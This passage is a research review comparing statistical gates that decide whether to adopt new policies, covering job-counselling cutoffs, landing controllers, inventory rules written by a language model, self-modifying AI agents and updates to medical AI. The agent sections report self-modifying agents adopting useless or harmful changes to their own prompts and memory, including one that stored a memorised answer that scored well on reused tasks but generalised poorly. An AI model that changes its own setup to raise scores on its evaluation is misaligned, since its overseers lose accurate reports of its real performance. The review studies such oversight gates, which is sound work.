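The experiments compared two versions of the 2015 gate, one using Hoeffding's inequality and one using a t-test, with two new gates called CSPI and CSPI-MT. Each gate used a fifth of the data to choose cutoffs and the rest to test them. Two of the tasks were synthetic, with 500 simulated datasets at each of ten error levels from 1% to 20%. The third used a French experiment in which 33,797 unemployed people received either privately or publicly run job counselling. The incumbent policy gave everyone private counselling, and the candidate policies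 gave public counselling to people above a certain age. Each simulated dataset contained 25,000 people drawn from this experiment.

The Hoeffding gate adopted no new cutoff in any of the three tasks, although at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the incumbent. Its formula required too large an improvement. In the counselling test, with 20,000 people and a 5% error level, a new cutoff had to raise the estimated re-employment rate by about 9.7 percentage points to pass, and hardly any change in who gets which kind of counselling could do that.

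At the same 5% level, both new gates passed candidates more than twice as often as the t-test gate on the synthetic tasks and about 1.5 times as often on the counselling data. At the strictest levels tested, they produced at least four times the expected improvement.

Most of this advantage comes from reducing noise. People's outcomes differ for many reasons unrelated to the treatment. The new gates predict each person's outcome from other characteristics and use the predictions to remove some of this variation from the estimate, while the 2015 gate uses the raw outcomes. In the synthetic tasks, the prediction model had exactly the right form, which real users can't count on, so the smaller advantage with the counselling data is a better guide to what they can expect.

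CSPI-MT also tests several cutoffs at once. A gate that uses only a fifth of the data to choose a single cutoff often picks one that fails. Testing ten unrelated cutoffs at a total error level of 5% would require each result to be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, instead of the usual 1.6. But neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so they tend to pass or fail together. CSPI-MT estimates how strongly the results are related and raises the 1.6 requirement only as far as necessary. Testing several cutoffs this way helped most in the task where the score was only loosely related to who benefited.

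A final synthetic task tested whether the gates prevent harmful adoptions. The treatment made people slightly worse off on average whatever their score, so treating nobody was the best policy and every adoption was a mistake. Simply choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a harmful adoption more than 80% of the time, while all the gates kept the rate below their error levels. The paper gives the size of these datasets as both 2,000 and 12,000. The 2015 experiments mostly lacked cases like this, and the approximate gates handled it well, but their guarantee holds only for large samples and, outside randomised experiments, only if nothing unrecorded influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared.

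Cho and colleagues recovered a large part of what the older gates missed without raising the error level, though they replaced an exact guarantee with an approximate one.

### Departing from a safe policy by degrees

An organisation can also adopt a new policy partially. Conservative bandits do this by limiting how far total results may fall behind the incumbent's. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than a policy already known to be safe. The user chooses a risk tolerance, the acceptable average rate of rule-breaking. In protein design, this could be the share of proposed proteins that nobody can make. The risk tolerance limits harm while the policy is in use, whereas a gate's error level limits the chance of wrongly adopting a policy.

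Suppose the safe policy takes action A 95% of the time and action B 5% of the time, while the new policy takes A 40% of the time and B 60%. A cap of 4 reduces the 60% to four times 5%, or 20%, and leaves the 40% unchanged. Scaling these to total 100% gives 67% for A and 33% for B. A cap of 12 or more leaves the new policy unchanged, and a low enough cap restores the safe policy.

The method chooses the cap using data from the safe policy. For each possible cap, it reweights the data to estimate how often the resulting policy would break the rule, then adds an allowance for the worst possible result in the next case. It starts at the lowest cap and moves up until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, then keeps the last cap that passed. It starts low because the risk may rise, fall and rise again as the cap increases, so a search from the highest cap could stop at a value that only looks safe.

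Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial version of molecular design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a simulator scored them and marked some as infeasible. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. With a risk tolerance above 0.6, the capped policy proposed fewer infeasible sequences and achieved slightly better final results than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. In another test, an algorithm chose which examples to learn from in three datasets. The capped version stayed within its tolerance of 0.2, and in some cases its predictions became more accurate than the uncapped version's.

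Caution did not reduce performance in these cases because infeasible actions were useless as well as forbidden. A tolerance above 0.6 is also very loose, since it allows more than half of all proposals to fail. A hospital would need a far stricter setting, and the molecular design result is little help in predicting how much improvement would remain there.

A related experiment measured the lost benefit directly. It split answers to medical questions by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, into separate claims, and a filter deleted the low-confidence ones. The user limits the share of false claims among those that remain, and the lost benefit is the number of true claims deleted. At the same limit, the method of Prinster and colleagues kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative guarantees that the limit will hold with high probability, whereas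 the new method guarantees only that it will hold on average, so some of the extra benefit came from the weaker guarantee.

The guarantee for policies is also an average over all cases and all the datasets the user might have collected, so a policy could meet the tolerance overall and still break the rule often for one group of patients. The guarantee also includes an allowance for how much the chosen cap would change if a single record were replaced. Exact weights take too long to compute, so in practice the method approximates them.

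### Landing controllers that need more runs

Some gates require a policy to meet a fixed standard, and good policies can fail because they have had too few test runs. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) trained software to land a simulated aircraft and required a success rate of at least 95%. A landing counted as a success only if the position, speed, angle and contact of both landing legs were within limits.

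Their gate begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates these probabilities after each run. It approves a controller once the probability that it meets the standard reaches 95%, and rejects it once that probability falls to 5%. Otherwise it continues testing. It makes no decision before run 30 and stops at run 100.

The gate rejected nine of twelve controllers after only 30 to 32 runs. Their observed success rates ranged from 41% to 90%, so these rejections were probably right. The gate approved one controller with a 99% success rate. Another landed safely in 95.7% of runs, which is above the standard, but after 100 runs the gate's estimated probability that it met the standard was only 57%. The gate neither approved nor rejected this controller, and controllers can't fly without approval.

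After 100 runs, a controller can pass only if it has failed at most once. Even 98 successes would give a probability of just 89%. The stated rule implies the following chances of approval within 100 runs:

| True success rate | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 96% | 15% |
| 98% | 49% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.5% | 93% |

A controller that fails 2% of the time, less than half as often as the standard allows, would therefore go without approval about half the time. (The reported stopping time for the approved controller, 74 runs, doesn't fit the rule. A controller with no failures would pass at run 58, and one with a single failure at run 92.)

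Much of this loss comes from the limit of 100 runs, which Jiang and Yang chose for illustration. A controller with a true success rate of 96% would need roughly a thousand runs for an even chance of approval. That is a small number to simulate, though it would be a lot of real landings. Running each controller many thousands of times would also have shown its true success rate, and therefore which refusals were mistakes. Jiang and Yang leave false rejections to future work, so nobody knows whether the controller with 95.7% was a missed improvement.

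### Inventory rules written by a language model

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a gate to rules for restocking a shop or warehouse. A language model writes an ordering rule as a short program, the system replays past demand to see what the rule would have cost, and the model uses the result to write the next one. A new rule replaces the best one found so far only if the lower confidence bounds on its savings are high enough when it is compared with both that rule and a reference rule the user trusts. Both comparisons include a margin in case future demand differs from the past.

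The experiments compared the chosen rule with the best of five classical ordering rules over the next 30 days. With 100 days of synthetic demand to learn from, the trained language model had lower costs than the best classical rule in 25 of 30 cases, saving an average of 15.9% in those 25. The same model without special training had lower costs in only 13. With a year of demand data based on real shop sales, the trained model had lower costs in 20 of 30 cases, saving an average of 9.2% in those 20. Two machine-learning methods had lower costs in 16 and 11 cases.

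The ten losses in the retail test were not necessarily harmful adoptions, because the gate protects against doing worse than the reference rule, which may not have been the best of the five. The win rates also don't measure how many good rules the gate rejected.

The exact version of the gate would probably have rejected nearly all of them. A search with 60 rounds can involve up to 125 comparisons, and the error level has to cover them all. With 100 days of data and a total error level of 5%, the Hoeffding bound is the average daily saving minus 41% of the largest possible daily saving. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is too conservative for short records. Their substitute applies a t-test to about 14 weekly averages, and they call it a practical heuristic that does not meet the conditions of their formal guarantee. The exact guarantee also requires fresh data for each comparison,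 or some other valid correction, because the model writes new rules after seeing how the old ones performed.

A third experiment shows that the remaining gains can be small when the incumbent is already good. Huang and colleagues simulated 96 versions of a standard inventory problem in which the pattern of demand never changes. The strongest classical rule orders enough to reach a target level, up to a fixed maximum per order. One rule discovered by the language model cut costs by more than 2% in 41 versions and raised them by more than 2% in 8, with an average saving of about 1.5%. Detecting a gain that small requires a lot of demand data, which a simulator can generate but a shop might need years to collect.

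### Drift and unmeasured harm

In most of these simulations, conditions stay the same between testing and deployment, but real conditions change. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. If a gate needs a month of visitor data to certify a policy that goes out of date within days, it will either block every update or certify policies for conditions that no longer exist. Waiting for more data doesn't solve this, because the oldest records become less relevant as new ones arrive.

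The inventory gate accounts for drift by requiring the lower bound on a rule's saving to exceed a margin. Huang and colleagues estimate this margin from past differences between savings in replay and savings in the period that followed. If the lower bound is 4% and the margin is 5%, the gate rejects the rule. More replay data can raise the lower bound, but it doesn't reduce the margin. In a business where demand changes a lot, the gate may therefore block moderate improvements permanently. Without the margin, it could adopt rules that worked only last year. Which mistake costs more depends on how fast demand really changes. Researchers can't learn that from an artificial demand series because they choose how fast it changes.

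Simulations also record only the harms that someone has programmed them to record. In the landing experiment, Jiang and Yang trained the controllers to maximise a reward for stable, successful landings, but some runs with high rewards still ended in unsafe touchdowns. They could see this because they had defined a safe landing separately from the reward, and the simulator recorded every part of that definition. A gate that tested only the reward could have approved those controllers even though its confidence bound was valid.

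In experiments that use real outcomes, the missing measure may not exist. The French counselling data used by Cho and colleagues record whether people found work within six months. If a new age cutoff moved more people into jobs that were badly paid or soon ended, adopting it would still count as an improvement and rejecting it as a loss.

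## Experiments with self-modifying AI agents

Some AI agents can change their own setup, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around the language model. A proposer, usually another call to a language model, reviews how recent tasks went and suggests a change, such as a new line in the prompt. The system runs the old and new setups on a sample of tasks, and a gate decides which one to keep. The next proposal starts from the setup the gate kept.

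Many of these agents use a greedy rule, which adopts any change that scores higher on the sample. The rule has no confidence threshold, so it serves as the ungated alternative in the experiments below.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the greedy rule on small language models answering school mathematics questions. The proposer could edit the prompt, and the sample had 40 tasks. Another 120 tasks, which the rule did not use, showed whether each adopted change had helped. In one set of runs, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on the other 120 tasks. The smallest model finished 4.9 percentage points less accurate than it started. The largest lost no accuracy, so many of the changes were more useless than harmful.

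Gao and colleagues traced one harmful change in detail. Their agent wrote programs, and the proposer suggested that it stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On a sample of 40 problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, for an average gain of 4 points. The standard error of such an average can be as high as 6 points, so the gain was weak evidence of improvement. The greedy rule adopted the change anyway. On 300 fresh problems, the share of test cases that the agent's programs passed fell from 75% to 67%.

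Reusing the same tasks makes this worse. In a separate stress test, Gao and colleagues let an agent learn from 20 questions and tested each change on the same 20. Its score on them rose by up to 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent was 2.2 points below where it had started. One adopted change stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga album. The agent then got that question right, but other questions containing the word "album" triggered the same memory, so the agent read fewer paragraphs. It did worse on thirteen test questions and better on none.

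### What a gate saves and what it misses

ZayxShawn's gate, called PACE, runs both setups on the same tasks, ignores ties and treats the other results as rounds of the betting game described earlier. It bets half its wealth each round and allows a 5% risk for each candidate, so the wealth must grow from 1 to 20. That takes eight wins if there are no losses. A change that breaks nothing must therefore fix at least eight tasks, which is 20% of a 40-task sample.

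To test whether the gate would miss a real improvement, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt for the proposer to find and remove. In each run, the gate adopted only the correct change. With the middle-sized model, the gate and the greedy rule both gained 57 points. With the largest, the gate gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. The gate also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped as soon as a result was clear.

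The gate was less effective on a milder planted fault, worth about 18 points. It recovered 14 points on average, while the greedy rule recovered all 18, although 17% of the greedy rule's adoptions were harmful. ZayxShawn concludes that the gate is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than adopting a change that doesn't help.

Wu and colleagues could count errors exactly, because they knew the true value of every candidate. In their numerical task, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves by cutting each into 8 to 64 slices, and each proposal changed the number of slices. The program's score was the percentage of curves it estimated accurately enough. The ungated rule adopted any change that did better in eight comparisons. The gate tested the changes that passed this screen in up to 1,024 more comparisons. Each rule went through 2,000 runs of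 40 rounds.

Under the ungated rule, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, and all of those runs adopted at least one that was harmful. With the gate, no run adopted a change that failed to improve the agent. The final score was 77.66% with the gate and 75.82% without it, but the gate required about nine times as many comparisons per run (2,848 versus 320). Rejecting every change would have left the score at 47.22%, so the ungated rule achieved about 94% of the gated rule's improvement.

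With a stricter standard of accuracy, the ungated rule made no mistakes. Both rules finished at 60.96%, but the gated rule used three times as many comparisons.

The risk budget for the whole series did not help in either case. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% risk in each test, with no limit on the total, also made no mistakes. It finished at 77.68% in the first version of the task and used fewer comparisons.

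### The price of a budget for the whole series

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows the possible downside of that budget. They generated artificial candidates. About a quarter had a large gain, a fifth had a gain of 0.05, three in ten had no effect and the rest lost 0.10. Each comparison gave a very noisy win or loss, and each test could use at most 512 comparisons after an initial screen of four. The table gives averages per run of 40 rounds. About 18 of the 40 candidates in each run were real improvements.

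| Size of the large gain | What the 5% risk covers | Improvements adopted | Final score | Runs with a non-improving adoption | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Each test | 5.36 | 1.303 | 3.95% | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | The whole series | 5.03 | 1.254 | 0.15% | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | Each test | 1.30 | 0.121 | 3.95% | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | The whole series | 0.32 | 0.031 | 0.15% | 6,737 |

The series-wide budget reduced the final score by about 4% when large gains were available, but by three quarters when the largest available gain was 0.10.

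In return, the stricter gate prevented almost no harm. Between 98.7% and 100% of the reduction in runs with errors came from runs whose only mistakes were adopting changes with no effect. In the weaker setting, the looser gate adopted one harmful change in 2,000 runs, an average loss of 0.00005 per run, compared with 0.09 of benefit that the stricter gate missed. A ratio based on a single harmful adoption is very rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand to favour the stricter gate. The calculation leaves out any loss from installing a useless change, which the simulation set at zero.

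Most of this loss comes from falling power. For a candidate with a gain of 0.10, the test had 28.7% power at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% at the tenth test in a series. The four-comparison screen stopped about 61% of such candidates before they reached the test, so the chance of passing both fell from 11.2% at the 5% level to 1.8% at the tenth test. Even at the 5% level, the test had well under half of the best possible power. Wu and colleagues tried spreading the bets over six sizes, including smaller ones suited to small gains, but this lowered power to 25.6% at the 5% level and 1.7% at the tenth test.

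They also ran the gate on a real learning system, an image classifier that proposed changes to its own learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. Each test compared the old and new versions on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right, so the gate adopted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better in development, but those counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it. On 12,804 images set aside for a final check, the rejected version was 0.04 points better, so the gate missed a negligible improvement at most.

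Training took about four hours in this experiment and each test took 32 seconds, so a ninefold increase in evaluations would hardly matter. For agents that rewrite their prompts, testing a candidate usually takes longer than producing it, because producing one takes a single call to a language model and testing it takes dozens of complete tasks.

### Five rules compared on the same agents

Gao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested agents on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic; and APPS, a set of programming problems. Each agent used either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash as its language model, giving six combinations of benchmark and model. For each combination and each rule, they did five runs of 30 rounds. In every round, the proposer wrote three changes, a quick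 screen on 20 old tasks picked one, and the gate tested it on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They measured the results on a separate set of 300 tasks.

The five rules were the greedy rule, PACE, two versions of the gate by Wu and colleagues (one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one on Bernstein's), and the paper's own gate, TRUST, which limits the share of adoptions that are wrong. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

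| Rule | Final gain, in points | Adoptions that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop during a run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |
| Series budget, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Series budget, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The two strictest gates together adopted three changes in 60 runs. Gao and colleagues had allowed them a 50% chance of making any wrong adoption during a run, which is a very generous error budget. But with 40 tasks, the Hoeffding version still needs an observed gain of 32 points to adopt the first candidate and 47 points to adopt the tenth. Changing the budget can't lower these thresholds much, so the gates needed more tasks.

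TRUST had the highest average gain, but it led the greedy rule by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points if all the runs are treated as independent. The results by combination show that this lead is fragile.

| Benchmark and model | Greedy gain | PACE gain | TRUST gain | TRUST minus greedy | Improving candidates accepted by greedy | Improving candidates accepted by TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
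| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | +3.7 | 40% | 18% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | +7.1 | 58% | 21% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | −4.8 | 60% | 12% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | +2.1 | 56% | 11% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | +0.7 | 51% | 12% |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | −1.5 | 38% | 13% |

The greedy rule had the higher final score on DROP with DeepSeek and on APPS with Qwen. Excluding HotpotQA with Qwen, the average difference in final score over the other five combinations is 0.03 points, so the two rules were about equal on this measure. They differed clearly in their mistakes. Nearly half of the changes the greedy rule adopted were not improvements, and its runs lost 5 points on average between their highest score and a later low.

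### How a gate can reject most improvements and lose little

TRUST rejected 79% to 89% of the improving candidates and still matched a rule that accepted half of them. This is partly because Gao and colleagues planted obvious faults in the starting agent. On HotpotQA, for example, its instructions were to answer with the first title it saw and ignore everything after it. Repairing a fault like that improves the agent far more than any later refinement.

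The Hoeffding gate adopted three changes. The averages and standard errors imply that one of them improved a HotpotQA run with Qwen by about 29 points, and that the other two each improved an APPS run with Qwen by about 27 points. TRUST's average gains on the same combinations were 27.7 and 26.5 points. One good repair was apparently enough to get the whole benefit, and once an agent has it, another candidate that would have fixed the same fault adds nothing.

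The count of improving candidates is also inflated. Gao and colleagues called a candidate improving if it scored higher than the incumbent on the 300 test tasks, and a change with no real effect will do that nearly half the time. The greedy rule accepted about half of the improving candidates, and nearly half of the changes it adopted were not improvements. Those figures are close to what chance would produce if most candidates made no difference. Many of the improvements that TRUST "missed" were probably not real.

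The number of missed improvements is therefore a poor guide to under-deployment. An agent can miss many small or duplicate improvements and lose little, while the agents behind the two strictest gates lost nearly everything by missing a single large one.

Final scores don't include the benefit lost while a good change waits. The greedy rule improved fastest at the start, and TRUST overtook it only in the later rounds. If the agents had been doing useful work throughout the 30 rounds, the greedy rule might well have produced more benefit in total. In the artificial experiment, Wu and colleagues did add up the score over all rounds, and the stricter gate was behind on that measure too, in all four versions they tried.

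### How much the tolerated loss explains

TRUST has three main settings: a budget of 0.30 for the share of wrong adoptions, a tolerated loss of 0.10, and a reuse correction of 0.01, which requires stronger evidence on tasks that earlier rounds have used. Gao and colleagues changed one setting at a time on HotpotQA with DeepSeek.

| Setting changed | Final gain, in points | Adoptions that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted |
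|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 10% | 18% |
| Budget 0.10 | 6.8 | 0% | 4% |
| Budget 0.50 | 11.3 | 18% | 23% |
| Tolerated loss 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerated loss 0.05 | 4.9 | 0% | 2% |
| Tolerated loss 0.15 | 11.6 | 58% | 66% |
| Reuse correction 0 | 11.0 | 23% | 20% |
| Reuse correction 0.03 | 7.1 | 0% | 13% |
| Reuse correction 0.05 | 2.8 | 0% | 10% |

The tolerated loss matters most. Without it, the gate adopted nothing in any of the five runs. With a tolerated loss of 0.05, the average score did not begin to rise until round 21, so most of the benefit came late or not at all.

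The reason is that TRUST, which also measures evidence as a gambler's wealth, keeps the ties. If the gate only has to show that a candidate is less than 10 points worse, each task on which the two setups score the same is mild evidence for the candidate. A change that does nothing ties on all 40 tasks and raises the wealth from 1 to between 5 and 9. With an even split of the budget, the first adoption requires a wealth of 100, so a useless change doesn't pass, but ties bring a good one considerably closer to passing.

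At a tolerated loss of 0.15, the same useless change reaches a wealth between 24 and 45. The required wealth falls to 25 after three adoptions and to 20 after four. From then on, the gate accepts almost any change that makes no difference, which is consistent with the jump in non-improving adoptions to 58%. The largest drop during a run also rose, from 0.02 points to 5.3, which is similar to the greedy rule's largest drop.

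On tasks that the gate has used before, a reuse correction of 0.01 lowers the tolerated loss from 0.10 to 0.08, and a correction of 0.05 lowers it to zero. That is probably why the gain fell to 2.8 points at the highest correction. Some correction seems useful, because the share of adoptions that were not improvements rose from 10% to 23% without it. But each of these figures comes from five runs, and the 10% is due to one run in which half the adoptions were not improvements.

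TRUST's results therefore depend heavily on the loss it tolerates, and they are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues' gates, which tolerated none. With the same 10-point tolerance, the Hoeffding version would have needed an observed gain of 22 points in its first test instead of 32, which repairs worth 27 to 29 points would usually have reached. PACE tolerated no loss but loosened the gate in another way, by allowing a 5% risk for each candidate with no limit on the total risk across the series. This is why it gained 10.2 points on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, close to TRUST's 11.6.

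TRUST's guarantee would also allow a series of adoptions that each lower the agent's performance by 9 points. No such series occurred here, and the measured drops were tiny. The protection came from the candidates themselves and from a head start too small to get useless changes adopted, but the guarantee doesn't ensure either of these for another agent.

When a language model divided TRUST's budget among the candidates, the final score was 44.9%, compared with 43.8% for an even division. Both figures have standard errors above one point, so using the language model may have made no difference.

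### A gate that adopted nothing

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) added a gate of this kind to an agent that repairs bugs in real open-source software. The agent could propose changes to its own instructions, its step limit and the point at which it must stop reading code and start editing. The gate ran the old and new setups on the same bugs and computed a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracted an allowance for how a change can alter the conditions of its own evaluation, and rejected the change if the result was too low.

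On a test of 52 bugs, the gate accepted no changes, which Sengupta noticed in the event log. The agent with the gate fixed 36 bugs, and a control run without it fixed 29. Both runs therefore used the same setup, and the difference of seven bugs was luck. Judged by the scores alone, the gate would have looked like the best component in the system. The full system, which left this gate out, fixed 34 bugs. Its advantage of five over the control is smaller than the difference between the two identical setups, so a single run can't establish it.

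The gate was left out because one round of testing took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else in the round. Sengupta found a way to reduce the loss from rejections by having the system keep any good repair that a rejected setup produces. The user benefits on that bug, but the agent doesn't get the better setup for the next one.

A simpler check in the same system worked better. Many of the agent's edits failed because the text they were meant to replace didn't match the file. The system tested an obvious remedy, stripping out stray formatting marks, on 34 failed edits and rejected it because it fixed none of them. In one case it adopted a different remedy, which raised the share of usable edits from 33% to 50%. Checking whether an edit applies takes seconds, while measuring how a new setup affects bug repair takes many long runs.

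### Few runs, short runs and planted faults

Noise as large as Sengupta found also affects the other agent experiments. ZayxShawn used three to five runs per condition, and Gao and colleagues used five. That is enough to show that the greedy rule adopts many useless changes, because the effect is very large, but too few to rank rules whose final scores differ by a point or two. Only the simulations by Wu and colleagues, with 2,000 runs each, can measure small differences, but their candidates were artificial or drawn from a table of seven options.

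The length of the runs also affects the results. Gao and colleagues stopped after 30 rounds, early enough that repairs to the planted faults dominated the result. In a longer run, the remaining improvements would be smaller, and none of these gates can reliably detect a gain of 2 or 3 points with 40 tasks, so the gated agents would mostly stop changing. The greedy agent would keep changing and accept some of the small gains along with many losses. Whether it would end up above or below the others depends on how good the proposer is by then.

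Agents in actual use may not start with faults like these. When ZayxShawn removed the planted instruction and the randomness in the answers, both the greedy rule and the gate adopted almost no changes, and accuracy hardly moved. The models were already close to the best accuracy that prompt changes could achieve, so on those tasks a gate could prevent very little harm and miss very little improvement.

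## Approval of AI software: medical devices and frontier models

Makers of medical AI can retrain a program whenever new patient records come in, but US regulators have long treated the retrained version much like a new product. The FDA approved each algorithm in a fixed, or "locked", form and reviewed later changes separately. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the approval documents of 416 AI devices up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of them at least once, but only six by retraining on new data. The most common update added a new task, such as finding ankle fractures as well as wrist fractures.

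The median time from an FDA approval to the next update was 17 months, counting only changes that led to a new approval and leaving out smaller ones. The approval requirement explains only part of this delay. New data, computing and expert labelling cost money, and a new feature is probably easier to sell than a more accurate version of an old one.

To see what locked programs might gain from retraining, the same researchers trained models to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three US hospitals. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland scored 0.645 on images from a Boston hospital. Retraining on 5,000 of the Boston images raised this to 0.883 but lowered the model's score on the Maryland images from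 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 and lowered it at the old one by an average of 0.176.

It would be right to accept most of these updates if Boston could run its own version, but to reject them all if every hospital had to run the same one. The choice of where an approval applies can therefore lose more of the updates' benefit than the choice of error level.

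### When each version only has to match the last

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, journal version 2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated automatic gates for updates to diagnostic software. In each period, the maker proposes a new version and the gate tests it on newly collected patient data. The tests measure sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither score falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises.

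They compared six rules. "Fixed" never updates and "Blind" approves everything. "Baseline" tests each candidate against the original version, and "Reset" tests it against the version now in use, both at a 5% error level per test. The other two, BAC and BABR, also limit errors over the series and compare each candidate with every version approved so far. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any stretch of 15 periods. BABR limits bad approvals relative to the number of versions that have proved better than their predecessors, so a maker with a record of real improvements is allowed more bad approvals.

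In the first simulation, the maker's versions slowly get worse. One loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each change is acceptable compared with the version before it, so Reset is correct by its own standard to approve it. But after both changes, the program is 1.25 points worse on both scores. Over 200 periods, Reset approved about nine changes, and both scores fell from about 79% to 72%. Drug researchers call this "biocreep", because a series of drugs can decline in the same way when each need only be nearly as good as the last. A stricter error level would slow the decline without stopping it. BAC approved about one change and lost no more than a point on either score, because a candidate also had to be acceptable compared with the original.

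The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity over the whole of each simulation, in per cent.

| Rule | Versions slowly worsen | Versions improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Versions retrained on growing data | Each version much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 68.2 |
| Blind | Falls to guessing | 76.2 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| Baseline | 78.1 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 77.9 |
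| Reset | 76.2 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 77.1 |
| BAC | 78.4 | 78.7 | 84.2 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 78.4 | 78.7 | 84.2 | 75.7 |

When versions mostly improve, the looser rules do better. BAC achieved about 72% of blind approval's average gain over never updating in the simulation with growing data, and about 66% in the last column. In both simulations, all the rules that update ended within a point of one another, so nearly all the loss came from late adoption.

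Feng and colleagues conclude that a gate can prevent gradual deterioration without giving up much benefit. That is fair when the gate is compared with Reset, which beat BAC by less than two points in the improving cases. It is less convincing if most updates are good, since BAC then trailed blind approval by about 8 points in one simulation and 4 in the other. The comparison also depends on how long the program stays in use, because BAC catches up once the program stops improving, while Reset keeps declining for as long as the maker submits worse versions.

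BAC can keep approving updates because its error budget covers only 15 periods. Each test uses up part of the 0.2, and the gate gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. An even split gives each test a level of about 0.013. With an endless window, the gate would never get any of the budget back and would exhaust it, as described earlier. But the short window allows two bad approvals on average over 150 periods. Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic gate can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggest that experts review the program thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the gate.

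BABR enlarges the budget only for versions that have proved better. Otherwise, a maker could enlarge its budget with every switch back and forth between two equally good versions. Makers of medical products have had reasons to make changes for their own sake, such as extending a patent or giving competitors a moving target. Gao and colleagues' gate for AI agents counts every adoption, so it seems open to this kind of switching.

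### When the patients change

A locked program can get worse as patients and the way doctors treat them change. Delaying an update can then leave patients with a declining program as well as without the improvement. But these changes also make test results less reliable. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the accuracy of each version rose and fell in cycles, so a candidate that was worse on average sometimes looked better. BAC approved some of these candidates and averaged 69%, compared with 71% for never updating, and it was 14 points behind by the end.

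*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a gate that learns how strictly to approve updates. It runs several approval rules at once, from nearly automatic to very strict, and gives more weight to those whose approved versions have recently made fewer errors. It can also abstain and leave a case to the doctor, for a fixed penalty. If the patient population changes by no more than a set amount between periods, the gate can be tuned to keep its average loss below the abstention penalty plus a tolerated loss. The simulations set the tolerated loss at 60% of the abstention penalty, so the guarantee is fairly loose.

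The best fixed rule differed across the four simulated settings. A version of the learning gate that chose among twelve rules did at least as well as the best of them in every setting.

Feng also replayed ten years of intensive-care records from Boston, using a program that predicted deaths and that its maker retrained every quarter. The locked program's error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Blind approval averaged 0.075, while the learning gate and a gate that used repeated tests both averaged about 0.08. There was little harm for any gate to prevent, and the learning gate moved steadily towards blind approval. The hospital had shifted the dates in these records at random for privacy, which would hide some of the real change. On restaurant and shop reviews, where the program predicted star ratings, the locked version's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over a decade, and the gate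 that used repeated tests did best.

The method needs the correct answer for every case in its test data, so it can't be used on programs that choose treatments, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the other treatment.

Updates accepted without a check on fresh data often bring no improvement. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) replayed updates on 12 clinical prediction tasks. A simple rule accepted updates whose validation score rose, and 20% of those brought no improvement on data set aside from the start. Sunaryono's gate uses some of the records to pick an update and the rest to test it, and accepts the update only if the lower bound on the gain exceeds half a point. None of the clinical updates it accepted was a false improvement.

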